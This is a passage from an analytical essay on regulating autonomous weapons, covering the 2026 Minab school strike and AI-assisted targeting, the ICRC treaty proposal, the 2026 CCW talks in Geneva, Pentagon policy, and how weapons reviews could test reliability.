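Anderson and Waxman added an objection to "meaningful human control" in 2017. They suspected that many governments and campaigners liked the phrase because each could interpret it differently. The United States could say that its weapons already had enough human control, campaigners could say that no truly autonomous weapon ever would, and other states could endorse the phrase while secretly developing such weapons. A treaty that relied on it would therefore probably disappoint.

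The criticism is fair, but the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is just as vague. The terms "excessive" and "feasible" in the law of armed conflict are vague too, though military lawyers have had decades to work out how to apply them.

A strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows why the quality of human control matters. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and there is no final count.

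American forces were using Maven to help plan attacks and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds or less, though many people were working at once. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

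The UN investigators concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and State Department rejected the report. Shalev writes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But by late November the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings.

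The role of AI remains disputed. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the unreleased Pentagon review cited outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on AI.

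EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believed a person had made the final decision. No public evidence shows that the missile selected its own target.

If Petraeus is right, neither a rule requiring only human approval nor a ban on autonomous weapons would have prevented the strike. This supports Anderson and colleagues' warning that the human role may mean little in practice. But it gives no reason to remove people, because an autonomous weapon relying on the same outdated information might have hit the same school, unless its sensors could recognise the children and it could stop.

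It is also unclear whether slower, less automated targeting would have avoided the mistake at Minab. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) compares it with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten misidentified civilians.

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have adequate safeguards. It says that people tend to defer to a machine's output, and that human control is meaningful only if users can cope with the speed and number of decisions. It also argues that an army cannot excuse poor checks by citing time pressure it created itself. The American command for the region has instead tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI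 Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

### Between a total ban and existing law

Human Rights Watch now calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons that combines prohibitions with regulations. The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021, and its proposal lies between a total ban and reliance on existing law alone. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

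Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. The treaty would also make the ICRC's limits on duration, area and number of strikes binding. Where feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Otherwise it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

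The table applies the three positions to some hypothetical weapons.

| May an army use it? | Human Rights Watch's 2012 ban | The ICRC's proposal | Existing law, as Anderson and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles at sea under supervision | Yes, if the crew can really override it | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised drone that hunts radars over an empty desert | Probably not | Yes, within set limits | Yes, if it is reliable enough there |
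| The same drone over a town | Probably not | No | Depends on its reliability and the expected civilian harm |
| A robot that chooses people to shoot | No | No | Only where it can reliably tell lawful targets from protected people |

The ICRC thinks a rigorous weapons review should already lead states to many of these limits. It also wants a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires, and because that law does not settle every ethical and humanitarian question.

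The proposal avoids some of the problems with a total ban because it would let armies keep many defences that depend on speed, and it restricts weapons more by what they attack than by how autonomous they are. But states could still cheat by reprogramming a machine that recognises tanks to recognise people. The limit on civilian presence could also be too strict. Read literally, it might stop an autonomous missile-defence system from protecting a city.

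The ICRC argues that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapons. Armies already use some autonomous weapons, but the ICRC says they typically use them only against military objects, so states may still have time to stop autonomous weapons that target people from becoming common. If such a weapon later proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, Anderson and Waxman would regard a ban on it as a mistake, but the ICRC would still object to the weapon on ethical grounds.

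## Gradual adaptation through weapons review, national policy and shared standards

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's alternative to a ban is mostly a procedure. They saw a rare chance, which they expected to be brief, to settle the rules before autonomous weapons reached the battlefield in large numbers. They wanted work to go on at three levels at once. States would move towards an international instrument, each government would write its own policy, and arms makers and armed forces would work out what to build and how to test and use it. Anderson and colleagues expected this last group mostly to carry out rules set at the higher levels, but they wanted engineers and officers in those discussions too, because often nobody else understands the practical problems.

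### An international text that comes last

Besides confirming that existing law applies, the international instrument could explain what commanders must know and ask before they deploy an autonomous weapon. It could also set rules for design features, such as an override switch, a way for the weapon to disable itself, or sensors that meet a minimum standard. The ICRC now wants some of the same features in a treaty, so it differs from Anderson, Reisner and Waxman more over timing and legal force than over design.

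Anderson and colleagues think states will comply with a legal instrument over time only if it largely codifies practices on which they have already converged. They warn that formal negotiations begun too early "tend to lock states into rigid political positions". They therefore prefer informal talks, and particularly like the model of the *Tallinn Manual* (2013). In that manual, commissioned by a NATO cyber-defence centre and edited by Michael Schmitt, legal experts set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Such a manual is not binding, but it can build agreement or expose disagreements. Anderson and colleagues want states to take a larger part in drafting a manual on autonomous weapons and to endorse the result.

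UNIDIR, a UN research institute, has produced something similar, a field manual on autonomous weapons. It presented the manual to diplomats in March 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The manual describes realistic operations on land, at sea and in the air, and lists legal questions that a government should consider in each. UNIDIR then ran four workshops on such scenarios for delegates in Geneva. Because the manual mainly offers questions, whereas the Tallinn experts proposed answers, it may help governments find out where they disagree but is less likely to resolve those disagreements.

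### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW has been the main test of Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's approach. States first held informal expert meetings there in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding.

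The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough but thinks the report's description of these weapons leaves key questions open. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, calls the report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

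The parties then met for a week in November to decide what to do with the draft. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control. By midweek 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

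Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Politico report that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

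The table follows the wording through the week, as Løvold reports it.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
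| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An "instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate", and its delegates said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Under the final text, the experts will report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that states made no commitment to binding rules. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, still called the outcome a significant step forward.

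Some of this record supports Anderson, Reisner and Waxman. States reached consensus in September after agreeing to leave the question of legal force open, but disagreed in November when they had to address it. This fits the paper's warning about rigid positions. By Thursday evening, one draft sentence would have had the instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". That is close to what Anderson, Reisner and Waxman proposed in 2014.

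But formal treaty negotiations never began, so they can't have caused states' positions to harden. The positions hardened during twelve years of the kind of preliminary discussion that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman recommended. The three also did not explain how to tell when states had converged enough, and wrote only of a "suitable future point". Under the CCW's consensus rule, that point comes only when the most reluctant state agrees.

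### The American directive after 2012

Anderson and colleagues accept that many details must stay secret, but they urge governments to publish their general policies and share good practice. They cite the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09 as an example.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but hardly changed its definition of an autonomous weapon system, replacing "a human operator" with "an operator". The directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how an army uses the weapon.

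The limits of the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons are also unclear. These weapons may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An example in Just Security is a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected. Another government could not tell from the public directive how the Pentagon would answer that question.

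President Trump ordered a further update on 5 June 2026 (dated in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days. That period ended on 3 September, the day before the Geneva experts adopted their report. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order does not require it to publish the new text, and provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

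The order's main aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI, though it also requires systems to be reliable, controllable and lawful. Under the order, the Pentagon must review the directive every year, which fits Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's wish for rules that change with the technology. But other states will find it harder to converge on an American standard if Washington can rewrite it every year, and harder still if they cannot read all of it.

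### How a review turns law into tests

Much of the authors' proposal depends on weapons review. Anderson and colleagues want lawyers to work with designers from the start, so that legal duties become design requirements like weight or range. Borrowing a phrase from a Pentagon advisory board, they write that these requirements must be "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable". The article gives only an outline of the process. Here is how it might work for a hypothetical drone that hunts mobile air-defence radars:

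1. Officers describe the intended use, including the targets, the places, the length of each flight, and what an operator can see and override.
2. Lawyers check that no treaty bans the drone and that it is not unlawful per se. They then look for settings in which it might break the rules on targeting. For example, it might mistake an airport's civilian radar for a military one.
3. Lawyers and engineers turn each worry into something they can measure, such as how often the drone attacks civilian radars or how quickly it breaks off when told to.
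4. Engineers test the drone together with its operators, in conditions like those of the planned missions, including enemy attempts to deceive it.
5. Lawyers approve the drone for the settings in which it passed. Officers write the limits into operating instructions and training.
6. Lawyers repeat the review if the design, the mission or the setting changes.

The third step requires a choice that the law does not make, because the law sets no acceptable error rate. Suppose reviewers chose the figure from the earlier city example, in which the machine could wrongly attack no more than one in 1,900 civilian objects. To show this with 95% confidence, the machine would have to pass about 5,700 civilian objects in tests without attacking any. (A machine that erred exactly once in 1,900 times would have a 5% chance of getting through that many, since (1 − 1/1,900)^5,700 is about 0.05.)

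Even this result would count only if the tests resembled the real city. Engineers could run many more trials in a simulator, but then the reviewers would have to trust the simulator.

An ICRC expert meeting in 2014 noted that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous systems. The White House order gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The order defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is a sensible engineering definition, but lawyers and commanders still have to decide what to require of a machine that encounters civilians.

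Faster procurement could also weaken legal reviews. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has studied how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. It notes in its briefing on the UNODA page that procurement is also when states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will work together. If governments shorten that stage, lawyers will have to start earlier, as Anderson, Reisner and Waxman advised, or do less.

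### Weapons that change after approval

A review covers one version of a weapon, used in a certain way. Learning in the field or an ordinary software update may make the weapon different from the version reviewed. The June order is meant to stop suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should at least let reviewers know which version the military is using, though they would still have to decide which updates need a new review.

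An army can also make a weapon more autonomous without changing the machine. Anduril, an American arms company, makes drones called Altius that can recognise and track targets by themselves. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. If an army dropped that rule, a review based on tests in which an operator approved each attack would provide little evidence of how well the drone chose targets alone. It might also be unclear whether the change required a new review, since lawyers could call it a new method rather than a new weapon.

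Networks make the problem harder. The experts' September report describes an autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called it a "functionally integrated combination". On EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the older wording would exclude the station, but the new wording might include it. A state might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

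Sari adds that a modern network may use different sensors, computers and weapons from one day to the next to find, check and attack targets, so it may be impossible to list the system's parts in advance. Reviewers could test every component separately and still miss an error that appears only when particular parts work together. They could approve only certain combinations, but this would give up some of the flexibility that makes networks attractive to armies.

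### When a supplier sets its own limits

Anderson and colleagues expected arms makers and armed forces to cooperate on testing. They did not discuss what should happen if a company wants stricter limits than its government does.

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute became a legal battle. The June order then required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people saw the rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

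The order also requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The government has good reason to require this, since commanders cannot plan an operation around a tool that its supplier might switch off, and they answer for the operation in a way the supplier does not. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also put responsibility on commanders, and their proposal gives companies no veto.

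But a review depends on what the developer knows about the system's failures. If a company refused to allow a use of its model because the model made too many mistakes, the refusal would be evidence for the reviewers to consider. The order makes no explicit exception for such a company, though it could cite the order's demand for reliable systems. A supplier that fears losing its contracts may not disclose its doubts, and the lawyers would then review the weapon with less information than its makers had.

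### Secret practice and the making of law

The main objection to building rules from practice is that the states with the most advanced weapons also produce most of the practice. They can develop a weapon, review it in secret, use it, and later present what they did as the standard. Reisner described the same process in 2009, when he told *Haaretz* in a discussion of targeted killing that a forbidden act becomes permissible if enough countries commit it.

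Secrecy is also a problem for the paper's plan because it makes customary law harder to establish. Other states can't follow a review they never see, or tell whether the government that carried it out felt legally bound to do so.

Even battlefield use can be hard to interpret. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but Just Security notes that the manufacturer disputes this. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous. Outsiders cannot easily tell what decisions the army had authorised the drone to make in either case, so it is hard to say what practice these states are following.

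Anderson and colleagues reply that early treaty talks would harden positions. If they are right, this is a reason to delay a treaty, but not to keep reviews secret. They also write that convergence needs "sufficiently transparent and open sharing of relevant information". Løvold draws the opposite lesson from November and argues that states serious about legal rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Those states could agree on a text without Russian or American consent, but the text would not bind either country unless that country joined.

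Governments have sound reasons for some secrecy. If an enemy learned that a drone misses targets in fog, it would move its tanks in fog. A government could withhold such results and still publish the rate of civilian errors it allows, the kinds of places where it tests, and the changes that trigger a new review. An enemy would learn much less from these, and other states would have something definite to copy or criticise.
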